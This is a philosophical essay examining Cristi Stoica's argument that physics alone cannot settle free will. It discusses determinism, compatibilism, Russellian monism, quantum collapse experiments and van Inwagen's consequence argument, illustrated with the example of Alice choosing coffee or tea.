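# Whether physics alone can settle free will, and why inner experience enters the answer

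## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers use "free will" to mean the kind of control over an action that makes it up to the person who does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of this control, one requiring that the person was able to do otherwise and the other that the person is the source of the action. Many philosophers require both. Physics is relevant because people are made of the same matter as everything else, and physicists have very successful laws for how that matter moves. It is hard to see how a person could have moved differently if the past and the laws together fix every movement of her body, or how she could be the source of movements that happen by chance.

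In *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, the physicist Cristi Stoica (2024) doubts that a good enough physics would settle whether we have free will, though people often argue as if it would. He thinks the idea of someone making a decision comes from our own experience of deciding, and that we bring it to the physics from outside. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of a paper mostly about something else, but if it works, it applies to every attempt to prove or disprove free will in a laboratory.

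In Stoica's example, Alice can have coffee or tea. If she has the coffee, a complete physical record of the event would give the state of every particle and field in her kitchen, including her brain, at every instant, and the laws by which each state leads to the next. Microphysics here means a description of this kind. The record would include the atoms of her hand closing round a handle and, a little earlier, charged atoms crossing the membranes of her nerve cells, but it would have no entry for "decides".

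Stoica does write down a quantum state for Alice. In quantum mechanics a wavefunction describes the state of a system, and Alice's has two parts:

*a* |Alice wants coffee⟩ |Alice drinks coffee⟩ and *b* |Alice wants tea⟩ |Alice drinks tea⟩

Here *a* and *b* are numbers whose squared sizes add up to one. The words between the brackets, such as "wants coffee", are labels Stoica chose, and the equation for how the wavefunction changes would work just as well with serial numbers in their place. To apply the label, someone had to recognise an arrangement of matter as wanting coffee.

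According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, neither the philosopher's nor the layman's notion of an event has any counterpart in modern physical theory. In its example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. An earlier state of the world entails that event only by entailing the whole physical state of affairs at the later time, and we pick the event out of that state.

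### The positions, applied to Alice

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every other time. If it is true, then the state of the world in 1900 and the laws entail that Alice has coffee this morning. It doesn't follow that anybody could have predicted this, since nothing inside the world could do the calculation. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that Alice would have had coffee whatever she wanted, because under determinism her wanting coffee is part of how the past leads to her drinking it.

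Libertarian free will (unrelated to political libertarianism) requires that Alice's choice be undetermined and that she be its source. Stoica remarks that indeterminism alone gives a person no more free will than tossing a coin does.

Stoica models what has to be added on *Human Freedom and the Self*, a lecture by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1964). Chisholm thought that responsibility conflicts with determinism, because if a man's beliefs and desires caused him to fire a shot, he could not have done anything else. He thought it also conflicts with the view that the shot had no cause, because then nobody was responsible for it. His solution was that the man himself, rather than another event, causes at least one event in the action. For example, Alice's hand lifts a cup, muscles move the hand, events in the brain move the muscles, and at least one of those brain events is caused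 by Alice and not by any earlier event. On this view, each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved", a privilege that some would reserve for God. Chisholm saw that it is hard to say how such an event differs from one that just happens, and Stoica relies on this difficulty.

Many libertarians require less than this. In *Free Will*, the philosopher Derk Pereboom describes a rival family of views, defended by Robert Kane and others, on which Alice's own wants and reasons cause her choice without determining it. These views don't require Alice herself to be a further cause.

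Compatibilists hold that Alice can be free even if determinism is true. On the oldest version, she is free if she does what she wants and nothing stops her. She wanted coffee, the jar was full and nobody held her arm, so she was free. Many later compatibilists also require that whatever produced the choice respond to reasons, so that Alice would have chosen tea if her doctor had warned her against coffee.

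Stoica describes compatibilism as the stronger view that determinism is *necessary* for freedom, or at least that chance must affect the process of deciding so little that the process is deterministic for all practical purposes. Some compatibilists did once believe this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism only as the claim that free will and determinism are compatible, and Pereboom reports that compatibilists typically accept indeterminism too, so long as it doesn't interfere with a person's control. The difference affects what a brain scientist would have to find to show that Alice has compatibilist freedom. If chance regularly tipped her decisions, she would lack it on Stoica's definition, but on the usual view it would depend on whether the chance interfered with her control.

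Hard incompatibilists think that we have neither libertarian nor compatibilist free will. Pereboom (2001), in *The contours of hard incompatibilism*, places every human choice on a range from events determined by factors beyond our control to events that nothing produces, with partly random events in between. He argues that no choice in this range has the freedom that responsibility requires, so the position does not depend on determinism, as the older "hard determinism" did. On this view, whether Alice's choice of coffee came from her past, from luck, or from a mixture of the two, she did not have the right kind of control over it.

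According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), hard incompatibilists deny that people have the kind of control that would make them deserve blame or praise simply for having done something. Suppose Alice knowingly took the last of her flatmate's coffee. A hard incompatibilist can agree that she did it on purpose and that the flatmate may ask her to explain herself, and deny only that she deserves to suffer for it. Stoica sets moral and legal responsibility aside at the start of his paper, so the position sounds more sweeping there than in Pereboom's work.

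Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or fixed by the physical. A physicalist thinks that a particle-for-particle duplicate of Alice's kitchen would contain a duplicate of her craving. Physicalism alone does not settle whether Alice is free. Stoica regards hard incompatibilism as its most logical conclusion, because on this view there are fundamentally only particles and fields obeying laws. He grants, though, that many physicalists (he cites Daniel Dennett and Sean Carroll) defend free will by defining it only in terms of how physical things behave.

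The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* classes physicalism, the view that everything is physical, as a metaphysical thesis, like the one attributed to Thales that everything is water. So a person who argues "it's all particles, therefore no free will" relies on a premise that is not itself a result in physics.

### The argument in five steps

Stoica was answering *The Multiverse Pandemic* (2022), a one-page polemic by Nicolas Gisin against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every measurement outcome with a non-zero share of the wavefunction happens in some world. Gisin objected that this brings determinism back, that nobody really chooses because all the alternatives happen, and that entanglement binds everything into one piece and leaves no room for creativity. He was more certain of his own freedom than of any equation, and concluded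 that the interpretation must be wrong. He had said much the same in *Are There Quantum Effects Coming from Outside Space-time?* (2010).

Part of Stoica's reply uses Alice's wavefunction. If she would like both drinks, she gets coffee in one world and tea in another, each because she wanted it. If she wants only coffee, then *b* is zero and there is no world in which she gets tea. Before this, he asks what anyone could show about free will from physics. His argument has five steps, though he doesn't number them.

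1. Microphysics has no terms for intention or choice. At that level there are only particles and fields "blindly following the physical law".
2. An experiment that other people can repeat reports only how matter behaves. Put Alice in a brain scanner a thousand mornings running and the result is a thousand records of signals from her head, each paired with a hand going to one cup or the other.
3. So anyone who reads this behaviour as Alice's decision has added something to it. Stoica counts the addition as a metaphysical assumption, meaning a claim about what exists or what causes what that no observation of matter's behaviour could confirm or refute.
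4. The addition comes from our own experience of choosing. Without that experience, Stoica thinks, it would probably never have occurred to anyone, just from examining matter, that there is such a thing as free will.
5. We extend it to other people because we take them to be like us. The experimenter has never felt Alice hesitate between the cups. She has felt herself hesitate, and assumes that something similar goes on in Alice.

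The conclusion is that physics alone proves no position on free will, whether sceptical or believing. A hard incompatibilist who infers from the thousand records that Alice never decided anything has also gone beyond the evidence in those records.

Step 1 gives the argument little support on its own, because microphysics has no term for coffee either, and nobody infers that chemists can't establish what is in Alice's cup. A chemist defines coffee by what it contains and what it does, and then checks. If a philosopher could define a choice in the same way, by its causes and effects, then finding one in Alice's brain would be difficult but would not require any reference to inner experience. Stoica replies that he knows of no model that defines free will by itself, without being interpreted in terms of experiences. This does not prove that no such model is possible. Compatibilists who define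 freedom as responsiveness to reasons will say that they have already supplied the definition. The dispute is over whether their definition captures what we meant by choosing or describes something else.

Step 4 has a similar gap. As Stoica words it, it is about where the idea of free will came from, but the origin of an idea doesn't settle what can later count as evidence for it. People presumably got the idea of heat from feeling warm, and now they use thermometers. For the conclusion to follow, experience must still be part of what we mean by "choosing", not just how we got the idea. I think most people would find this plausible for choosing, though not for heat. It still needs its own argument.

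Following the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, Chisholm suggested that we get the concept of a cause from experience of our own power to produce effects. If he is right, much of our description of the world draws on inner experience, and it would be odd if the idea of a decision did not. But physicists manage to find out what causes what, wherever the concept came from, so a concept's origin in experience can't be enough to stop physics from answering a question that uses it.

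Stoica is right to qualify step 5 with "perhaps", because likeness to ourselves is only one reason to credit Alice with decisions. Another is that doing so helps us predict her behavior. If we suppose that Alice wants coffee and believes there is some in the jar, we can predict where her hand will go without knowing anything about her atoms.

### How much Stoica claims

Stoica compares the physical laws to the skeleton of any discussion of free will, and metaphysical assumptions to its flesh. He says he doesn't know whether physics can prove any position on free will and that, as a physicist, he doesn't know what free will is or whether it exists. Because he can't be sure that this limitation belongs to mathematics and physics, he says he must assume it is his own.

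Stoica claims that physics limits the possible answers about free will but doesn't determine which one is correct. He doesn't claim that physics is irrelevant, and most of his paper is about which kinds of freedom fit which kinds of physics. On his account, physics can help establish whether matter behaves deterministically and whether influences run backwards in time. Libertarian free will then depends on whether a brain can use quantum chance, or the branching of worlds, in reaching decisions. Compatibilist free will depends on whether a brain can carry a decision through to the intended result despite noise.

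Scientists could find these things out, and some of the findings would count against libertarianism. Pereboom points out that even if quantum events are truly random, the randomness may nearly vanish at the level of nerve cells, as it does in roads and bridges, whose engineers can ignore it. If everything Alice did were 99.9 per cent probable given what came before, her choices would be undetermined in a technical sense that made no practical difference. If neuroscientists found this, a libertarian who believes that coffee and tea were both live options this morning would have trouble defending that belief. The compatibilist and the hard incompatibilist could accept the finding and still disagree about whether Alice was free.

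Stoica seems to forget his own second step when he writes that neuroscience shows, in many instances, that we could not have done otherwise even though we felt that we could, and so libertarian free will is at least often an illusion. But brain recordings are also reports of how matter behaves. They can count against a libertarian choice only if we assume what such a choice would look like in a brain, for instance that nothing earlier in the brain settles it. The weaker claim allows the recordings to be evidence under that assumption, but the remark would contradict the stronger claim.

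Physicists haven't settled whether the quantum world is deterministic. It is deterministic in David Bohm's theory, where hidden particle positions fix every outcome, but not in the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, where wavefunctions collapse at random. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe as a whole is deterministic, though each observer inside it sees chance. Better physics may one day decide between these theories, but Stoica's argument concerns what would still be undecided afterwards.

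Even a proof of determinism might not rule out libertarian free will. Stoica suggests that the initial state of the universe could contain blanks, which later choices fill in. Alice's choice of coffee would then help to fix the initial state, from which the deterministic laws would lead to her coffee. She could be Chisholm's prime mover even though the laws leave nothing to chance. Few libertarians will want this strange picture, but if it is coherent, a physicist who established deterministic laws would have refuted only those libertarians who also believe that the past was complete before Alice chose.

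## What a microphysical description contains

Stoica's argument starts from the claim that microphysics has no terms for intention or choice. To describe anything, a physicist needs a state, which is a list of facts about a system at one moment, and a law, which is a rule for getting from that list to the list for another moment.

For two particles that obey Newton's laws, the state consists of the mass, position and velocity of each, and the law specifies the force that one exerts on the other at any distance. For example, particle A might have a mass of one kilogram and particle B a mass of two, and they might start at rest ten metres apart, where they attract each other with a force of four newtons. Dividing force by mass gives an acceleration of four metres per second squared for A towards B, and two for B towards A. After a tenth of a second, A is moving at 0.4 metres per second and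 B at 0.2, and the gap has shrunk by three centimetres. A physicist can then work out the force at 9.97 metres and repeat the calculation to get another list of positions and velocities.

With more particles the calculations get much harder, but the result is the same kind of list. Alice alone contains several thousand trillion trillion atoms, and a complete Newtonian record of her morning would list the mass, position and velocity of each one at every instant, covering every movement in her hand and brain. With enough time, a reader could find out from this record whether Alice picked up a cup, by looking for a cup-shaped cluster of atoms with a hand-shaped cluster around it. This works because "cup" and "hand" are words for how matter is arranged and what it does. People who disagree about Stoica's first step disagree about whether "chose" is also a word of that sort.

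### Alice's two branches

In quantum mechanics the state is a wavefunction, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of all the particles at once. The law is the Schrödinger equation. Its solution is

|ψ(t)⟩ = e^(−iH(t−t₀)/ħ) |ψ(t₀)⟩

Here |ψ(t₀)⟩ is the state at the start, |ψ(t)⟩ is the state at a later time *t*, and ħ is a constant of nature. H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, including the energy of the forces between its parts. The starting state and the Hamiltonian together determine the state at any later time. Probabilities enter through the Born rule, under which the chance of a measurement outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude.

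If *a* in Alice's wavefunction is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, their squares are 0.64 and 0.36. On an interpretation in which measurement collapses the wavefunction, she has a 64 per cent chance of getting coffee. On the many-worlds interpretation, she gets coffee in a branch with weight 0.64 and tea in a branch with weight 0.36. The physicist's calculation gives either a later wavefunction or a pair of probabilities.

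Written out in full, the coffee branch would be an enormous table of particle arrangements with an amplitude for each. To label it "Alice drinks coffee", someone has to sort the arrangements into those with coffee and those with tea, which a chemist could do. To label it "Alice wants coffee", the chemist would have to know which arrangements of a brain amount to wanting coffee, and the table doesn't contain that information. She could question Alice on many mornings and record her brain state each time, but she would then be relying on Alice's reports of her own experience. Or she could count whatever brain state normally leads to getting coffee as wanting it, but that would be adopting a functional definition.

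Stoica also adds a preference to the physical description when he says that if Alice wants only coffee, then *b* is zero. In the physics, *b* is zero because of the starting state and the Hamiltonian. It would also be zero if Alice were out of tea. A physicist can tell these cases apart by examining the tea jar, but needs to know which brain states are preferences before attributing the zero to what Alice wanted.

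In *What makes you an observer?*, Stoica (2025) argues that even the label "position" has to come from outside the microphysical description. He is responding to a proposal by the physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh that an abstract state and the Hamiltonian completely describe the world, and that space and everything in it follow from them. To say where anything is, a physicist must know which mathematical operators stand for positions. Stoica shows that any set of position operators can be transformed into infinitely many others without changing the form of the Hamiltonian. The same state then describes different worlds depending on which set the physicist uses. With one set there is a red apple on the kitchen table, and with another there is a green one or none.

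An observer's brain is part of the universe too. Stoica argues that for every structure like hers whose memories match its surroundings, there are infinitely many whose memories do not. If structure were all there is, she would have no reason to think her own memories matched, and she would know nothing about the external world. But we do know things about it. He concludes that matter has an intrinsic nature beyond structure, that this nature makes some structures sentient, and that through sentient observers it determines what each operator means.

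The first half of this is a good argument against describing the world by a bare state and a Hamiltonian, but the conclusion about sentience needs more support. A follower of Bohm, who believes that particles really have positions in space, can say that position's special status is a basic fact about matter. She would agree with Stoica that structure isn't everything but see no reason to bring in minds. Stoica says that his conclusion requires no metaphysical assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where anything added to the uninterpreted physics is metaphysical.

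### Russell and Eddington

The idea that physicists learn how things are related but not what they are is about a century old. Bertrand Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, explained it by comparing physics with arithmetic. The laws of arithmetic are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but with suitable meanings for "plus" and "times" they are also true of any endless series with a first term and a next term after each. Someone who knew only the laws wouldn't know which series they were about. Russell wrote that physics, as a deductive system, similarly reveals "only certain mathematical characteristics" of its material and nothing about the material's intrinsic character. In the example of the two particles, A's mass of one kilogram determined only how much A accelerated under a given force.

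Russell noticed that this affects the evidence for physics as well. Astronomers calculate where the sun and moon will be, but that we shall *see* an eclipse is a further claim, and he complained that the step to it was "vague and casual" compared with the calculation. The example partly hurts Stoica's case, because astronomers predict what people will see very reliably though "see" isn't in their equations, so a missing term doesn't always make a question unanswerable. It also helps the case, because astronomers can do this by already knowing, from having eyes, which conditions go with seeing something. A neuroscientist who predicted Alice's choices from her brain would need similar knowledge.

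Russell's claim is too strong if it means that we know *only* structure. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that, given enough things, one can always define relations among them with any structure one likes. Knowing only that the unperceived world has a certain structure therefore tells us little more than how many things are in it. Stoica's apple is a quantum version of the same problem. Physicists must know at least that some of the relations they describe are distances, intervals of time or causal influences. Stoica's first step still holds after this correction, because a list of distances, times and influences doesn't include choosing either.

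In *The Nature of the Physical World*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington (1928) called the matter of physics "a schedule of pointer readings". His example was an examination question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. In the student's calculation, the elephant is only two tons, read from a weighing machine, the hill is sixty degrees, read from a plumb line against a protractor, and the soft turf is a coefficient of friction. Eddington thought that physicists who look for the stuff behind the readings only find more readings. He suggested that we could rewrite atomic theory in the nonsense words of "Jabberwocky", with eight slithy toves gyring in oxygen and seven in nitrogen, and lose nothing so long as we kept the numbers.

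Eddington concluded that the stuff of the world is something like mind. Russell preferred to call it "neutral stuff", which physics and psychology each describe in part. Eddington objected that this implies two ways of approaching it, when our only way is through direct knowledge of our own minds. Eddington's argument is weak because, even if physics does not describe the nature of matter, knowing our own minds from inside is not evidence that the rest of the world resembles them.

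His "Jabberwocky" test is more useful because we can apply it to Alice. The difference between oxygen and nitrogen survives translation into nonsense words because it is a difference in number. A compatibilist can say that the difference between choosing coffee and being forced to drink it would also survive, because it lies in what caused her to drink it and what would have led her to drink tea instead. Someone who thinks choosing is partly a matter of what it is like for Alice will say the translation leaves that part out.

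### From structure to more structure

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003), the philosopher David Chalmers turned these ideas into a three-premise argument about consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be a person.

1. Physical descriptions give only structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged in space or in some abstract range of states, and how those arrangements change.
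2. Anyone who starts from facts about structure and dynamics can deduce nothing except more facts of the same sort.
3. What it is like to be someone is not a fact of that sort.

It follows that nobody could deduce what Alice is experiencing from even a complete physical description of her. Chalmers doesn't think better physics would help. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, and he expects their successors to do the same.

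Under the second premise, biologists can still deduce from physical facts that something is alive, because by "alive" we mean roughly that it does certain things, and physical facts determine what it does. Chalmers calls this link a "conceptual hook" and thinks consciousness lacks one.

Chalmers counts the control of behaviour among the "easy problems", which scientists can solve by finding a mechanism. Comparing two drinks, settling on one and reaching for it would seem to belong there. If that is all there is to deciding, someone with unlimited reasoning power could deduce from the complete record that Alice decided. It would matter no more that microphysics has no word for deciding than that it has none for water or organisms. Chalmers's argument excludes only the *experience* of deciding from what could be deduced this way. This helps Stoica if that experience is part of what deciding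 is. People who reach for the same mug every morning without thinking may doubt that it is.

Chalmers counts facts about space as structural, but he also defines spatial words by the experiences that things in space cause in us. Luke Roelofs reports in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers object that this makes the second premise of the structure-and-dynamics argument trivially false. If "round" means "having the shape that normally causes experiences of roundness", then the fact that Alice's cup is round already implies something about experience. Roelofs repairs the premise with a small change. Still, if Chalmers is right about spatial words, inner experience enters the description of the cup as well as the description of the choice, so free will is less of a special case than it seemed.

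*Not All Structure and Dynamics are Equal* makes the other criticism, that Chalmers considers only "extrinsic" structure. It takes the idea of "intrinsic" structure partly from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as one whole. Physics might then contain more than Chalmers allows. But someone who doubts that extrinsic structure implies experience can ask why intrinsic structure should, and integrated information theory assumes that it does.

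### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Russellian monism tries to solve two problems. Physicists describe mass as a tendency to resist acceleration, without saying what has the tendency. Experience seems to have no place in the physical description. The Russellian monist suggests that experience, or some simpler ingredient of it, is the inner nature of the things that physicists describe from outside. The version with simpler ingredients is called panprotopsychism. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) presents Russell's own view as holding that the physical and the "proto-psychic" are two ways of approaching the same event.

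Most people find this strange, since it suggests that something about electrons is faintly mind-like. Chalmers thinks there are no strong reasons to reject it and points out that it fits existing physical laws as they are.

The view that experience is the inner nature of matter fits the laws of physics so well that it implies little about choice. Suppose that the movement of charged atoms in Alice's brain is, in its inner nature, her wanting coffee. Then her wanting coffee moves her hand. This answers the worry that experience is a by-product of the brain with no effects, and that Alice would have reached for the same cup without feeling anything. A compatibilist will welcome that, because Alice's felt wants now affect what she does. But the atoms still follow the same laws, and if those laws are deterministic, the past and the laws still entail that she has coffee. A libertarian gains nothing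 unless the laws allow more than one outcome, and a hard incompatibilist can accept the whole view and add that Alice was not the source of her wants.

Russellian monists also have to explain how countless particles, each with its own proto-experience, combine into a single person. Chalmers calls this combination problem easily the most serious for the view. The problem is especially awkward for anyone who hopes to get free will from Russellian monism, because a free choice needs a single chooser.

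The physicist Rodolfo Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, offers a solution based on entanglement, in which a quantum system has properties that its parts lack. For example, two entangled particles can have a definite total spin even though neither has a definite spin of its own. Gambini suggests that a conscious subject is an entangled system in the brain and that the system as a whole has the experience. An act of will, in his proposal, is an interaction in which the system triggers nerve cells to fire. Since quantum laws don't fix the outcome of such an interaction, he thinks a person can make independent choices.

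This view involves much stronger claims about choice than ordinary Russellian monism does, and there is little evidence for it. Gambini says that outcomes are random in simple systems, so he needs a reason to think they aren't random in Alice. If her brain follows the Born rule, her choices will look random to everyone who records them, and if it doesn't, quantum mechanics is wrong about brains. His account also requires robust entangled states in the brain that are linked to the firing of nerve cells, and he writes that evidence for these may yet emerge.

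### Adding a mind to the physics

Choices may come from something physicists have not yet found. Chalmers notes that they recognise four basic forces and that nothing rules out a fifth, associated with a mental field. This would be a modern form of dualism, Descartes's view that mind and matter are different things and that the mind acts on the body.

Stoica replies that a mind-stuff would need laws too. Deciding means changing from one state to another, so the mind-stuff must have states and some rule, deterministic or not, for how they change. If it also interacts with matter, the two form a larger system with one set of laws, and the openings that Descartes wanted in the causal chain are, in Stoica's words, "just gates to a larger causal chain". In the list of particles, this would mean adding a column headed "Alice's will", with a rule for how its entries affect the atoms and how the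 atoms affect them. The physicist would calculate as before, and the question of whether Alice was free would arise again for the larger system.

Jenann Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, gives a reason to think that physicists would treat a new ingredient this way. If consciousness makes an observable difference to how matter moves, they can detect it by that difference, and it then counts as physical for the purposes of physics. Similarly, Chalmers imagines that if there were gaps in the physics of the brain, observers might fill them with new entities, which he calls "psychons", and describe these purely by what they do. A dualist would add that psychons are experiences on the inside, but she couldn't learn this from the gaps.

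Stoica's reply works against anyone who hopes that an extra kind of stuff would by itself make Alice free. It works less well against Chisholm, whose agent is a prime mover unmoved and has no states that develop according to a rule. Stoica assumes that a mind must have laws to be logically consistent, but there is no contradiction in an agent whose acts fall under no law, even a probabilistic one. The new column would then have entries that nobody could calculate from anything. Physicists would presumably call them random, so Chisholm still could not prove his case from the physics.

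Hans Liljenström, who builds computer models of the brain, agrees in *Can physics and neuroscience allow for free will?* (2025) that agency has no place in physical theory, but he concludes that science has to change. Scientists now explain events either by natural law or by chance, he writes, and neither leaves room for a will. Physicists developed their laws for simple, lifeless things. Newton tested his on no more than two interacting bodies, and the motion of three or more was too complicated to calculate accurately. Liljenström sees no reason to expect such laws to determine what people do. He thinks they only restrict us, for example by preventing us from unscrambling an egg. (The philosopher Michael Esfeld goes further and holds that laws merely summarise what happens.) Liljenström wants a science "beyond chance and necessity", in which conscious intentions affect matter.

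One of his examples is mistaken. He says that Newton's first law, by which a moving object keeps moving unless an external force acts on it, fails for organisms because they can stop themselves by willpower. But when Alice stops walking, she pushes against the floor, and the floor's push on her is an external force. If she were floating in empty space, she couldn't stop however hard she tried. The laws can also govern the motion of three bodies even though that motion is difficult to calculate.

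There is also evidence against a large effect of the kind he wants. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which favours the idea that consciousness does something, existing physics describes the movements of living creatures very well, with no dramatic anomalies, so any new influence on them would have to be very subtle.

In Liljenström's model of decision-making, groups of simulated nerve cells represent the options, and the model gives each option a value based on its expected consequences. A random number generator then influences which option wins. He suggests that in real people a more or less free will may be what keeps us from slavishly following the brain's best calculation. The will, if it exists, would then play the role that random numbers play in the model. He accepts that we currently can't tell from outside whether a person acts from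 free will, from chance or from a complex interaction of laws, and that no scientific method can at present show whether free will exists.

His experience of existing and being conscious persuades him that it is real. A science that took this experience as evidence would certainly be larger than physics, but some of its evidence would be available only to the person having the experience, so other people couldn't repeat the observation.

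## Whether deterministic laws settle the question

People who think physics has refuted free will usually have determinism in mind. They need evidence that the laws of nature are deterministic and an argument that nobody can choose freely under such laws. Physicists don't have the evidence yet and may never have it, because deterministic and indeterministic quantum theories predict the same results for almost every experiment anyone can do.

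### Deterministic and random quantum theories

Textbook quantum mechanics is not deterministic. Between measurements the wavefunction follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, but a measurement makes it "collapse" at random to a state with a single outcome. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, ask why measurements should follow a separate law, and what happened before there were any laboratories.

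Dropping the special law creates a different difficulty. Suppose an instrument's needle swings right if an atom decays and stays left if it doesn't. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the needle as well as the atom, the resulting wavefunction is a superposition, with one part in which the needle is on the left and another in which it is on the right. Nobody has ever seen a needle like that. Physicists call this the measurement problem, and some of their proposed solutions are deterministic while others are not.

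In Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles have definite positions at all times. The Schrödinger equation governs the wavefunction, and a second deterministic law gives each particle's velocity from the wavefunction and the positions of all the particles. The needle is on the left or the right because its particles are. Probabilities are needed only because nobody knows exactly where the particles started. If their positions are distributed according to the Born rule at one time, they stay distributed that way, and the theory makes the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics. Allori and Bricmont point out that better instruments can't remove this ignorance, since the instruments' own particles are distributed in the same way. In such a world Alice's coffee would be determined, but nobody who had to interact with her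 to learn about her could know her particles' exact positions.

The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic because it keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds nothing to it. A measuring device's needle swings right in one world and stays left in another, and an observer can be ignorant only of which world she is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) illustrates this with an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill. While he sleeps, someone moves him to room A or room B depending on the outcome of a quantum measurement. When he wakes, before opening his eyes, he can sensibly ask which room he is in, although there was no earlier fact about the outcome for him to be ignorant of.

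Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber changed the Schrödinger equation in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories* explains their theory, known as GRW. At random moments, each particle undergoes a "hit" that squeezes its wavefunction into a region about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. A given particle is hit only once in a few hundred million years, so a single atom behaves almost exactly as in ordinary quantum mechanics. But a needle contains about 10²³ particles, and when it is in a superposition of left and right, a hit on any one of them puts the whole needle in one place. The first hit comes within about a ten-millionth of a second. Where the hit lands is random, with probabilities close to those of the Born rule.

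### Testing for collapse

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no realistic experiment could distinguish Bohmian mechanics from many-worlds. In collapse theories, however, spontaneous collapse should have effects that physicists can look for.

One effect of GRW is that large objects should stop showing quantum interference. Pedalino and Hornberger (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, report interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, each with its position spread over more than ten times its diameter. This doesn't rule out GRW, because the clusters weigh only about 170,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom. At the original GRW rate, a cluster that size would take a hit roughly once in two thousand years.

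The random process that causes collapse would also jostle charged particles, making them give off X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these X-rays with a dark matter detector that holds about six tonnes of liquid xenon under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They found no significant excess. Their main result concerns a continuous version of GRW, in which the wavefunction drifts towards one location instead of jumping there. The X-ray rate depends on the strength of the collapse divided by the square of the distance over which it acts. With the values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed, this ratio is 0.01 per second per square metre, but the xenon data limit it to at most about 0.003. Aprile and colleagues exclude the original values at 9.1 standard deviations.

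So it is no longer quite true that all three theories fit the data. The continuous version of the collapse theory, with its original parameter values, does not fit if the noise that causes collapse is "white", meaning equally strong at all frequencies. Versions with weaker collapse, or with little high-frequency noise, are still possible.

Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse, and many people thought a 2021 experiment at Gran Sasso had refuted them. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on that experiment, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that it refuted something narrower. The theory has to smear the mass of each atomic nucleus over some distance, because otherwise collapse would be instantaneous. The germanium detector recorded 576 events where the team expected 506 from ordinary sources.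 This wasn't a compelling excess, so the smearing distance had to be at least eleven times what the simplest version of the theory gives. But the X-rays the experiment looked for follow only from Diósi's equation for how collapse proceeds. Penrose has a formula for how long a superposition lasts but no such equation, so the experiment did not test his proposal.

Collapse theorists can't keep weakening the collapse to escape experimental limits, because it still has to explain why nobody sees a needle in two places. A common requirement is that a just-visible disc of graphene must collapse within about a hundredth of a second, roughly the time resolution of the human eye. Future experiments may therefore rule out the simpler collapse theories.

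Even that would not establish determinism, since Gisin has proposed an indeterministic version of Bohmian mechanics. Discovering collapse X-rays would not refute determinism either. Esfeld (2019), in *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, points out that adding further quantities to a law that looks random may make it deterministic, and that accounting for gravity might do this for collapse. He thinks physicists have good reason to look for deterministic laws, because they carry the most information. That is a sensible policy for choosing theories, but it isn't evidence that the world is deterministic.

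### The consequence argument

Suppose determinism is true anyway, so that the laws and the state of the world in 1900 entail that Alice has coffee this morning. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument that she is then not free, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Applied to Alice, it goes like this:

1. If determinism is true, Alice's having coffee is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past.
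2. It is not up to Alice what happened before she was born.
3. It is not up to Alice what the laws of nature are.
4. The consequences of things that are not up to Alice are not up to her either.
5. So, if determinism is true, it is not up to Alice that she has coffee.

The first premise does little more than define determinism. The others all contain the phrase "up to Alice", which doesn't correspond to anything in a list of particles and fields.

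It seems obvious that the past is not up to Alice, but this doesn't follow from the deterministic laws, because they work in both directions. In the earlier example of two attracting particles, a physicist who knows that they are 9.97 metres apart, and how fast they are moving, can calculate that they were at rest ten metres apart a tenth of a second ago. In the same way, the laws and the state of the world this morning entail the state of the world in 1900. We think 1900 is fixed and this morning was open because we have never found a way to affect the past. This is an excellent reason, but it concerns what people can bring about, and "people" and "bring about" are not terms in the equations either.

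The premise about consequences has a weakness. Suppose Alice owns a fair coin and never tosses it. The coin doesn't land heads, and this isn't up to her, since she can't make a fair coin land heads. It doesn't land tails, and this isn't up to her for the same reason. Together these facts imply that the coin lands neither way, which is up to her, because she could have tossed it. Defenders of the argument can repair it by counting a fact as up to Alice if she could have done something after which it *might* have been otherwise. The coin's not landing heads was then up to her, because she could have tossed it and it might have landed heads.

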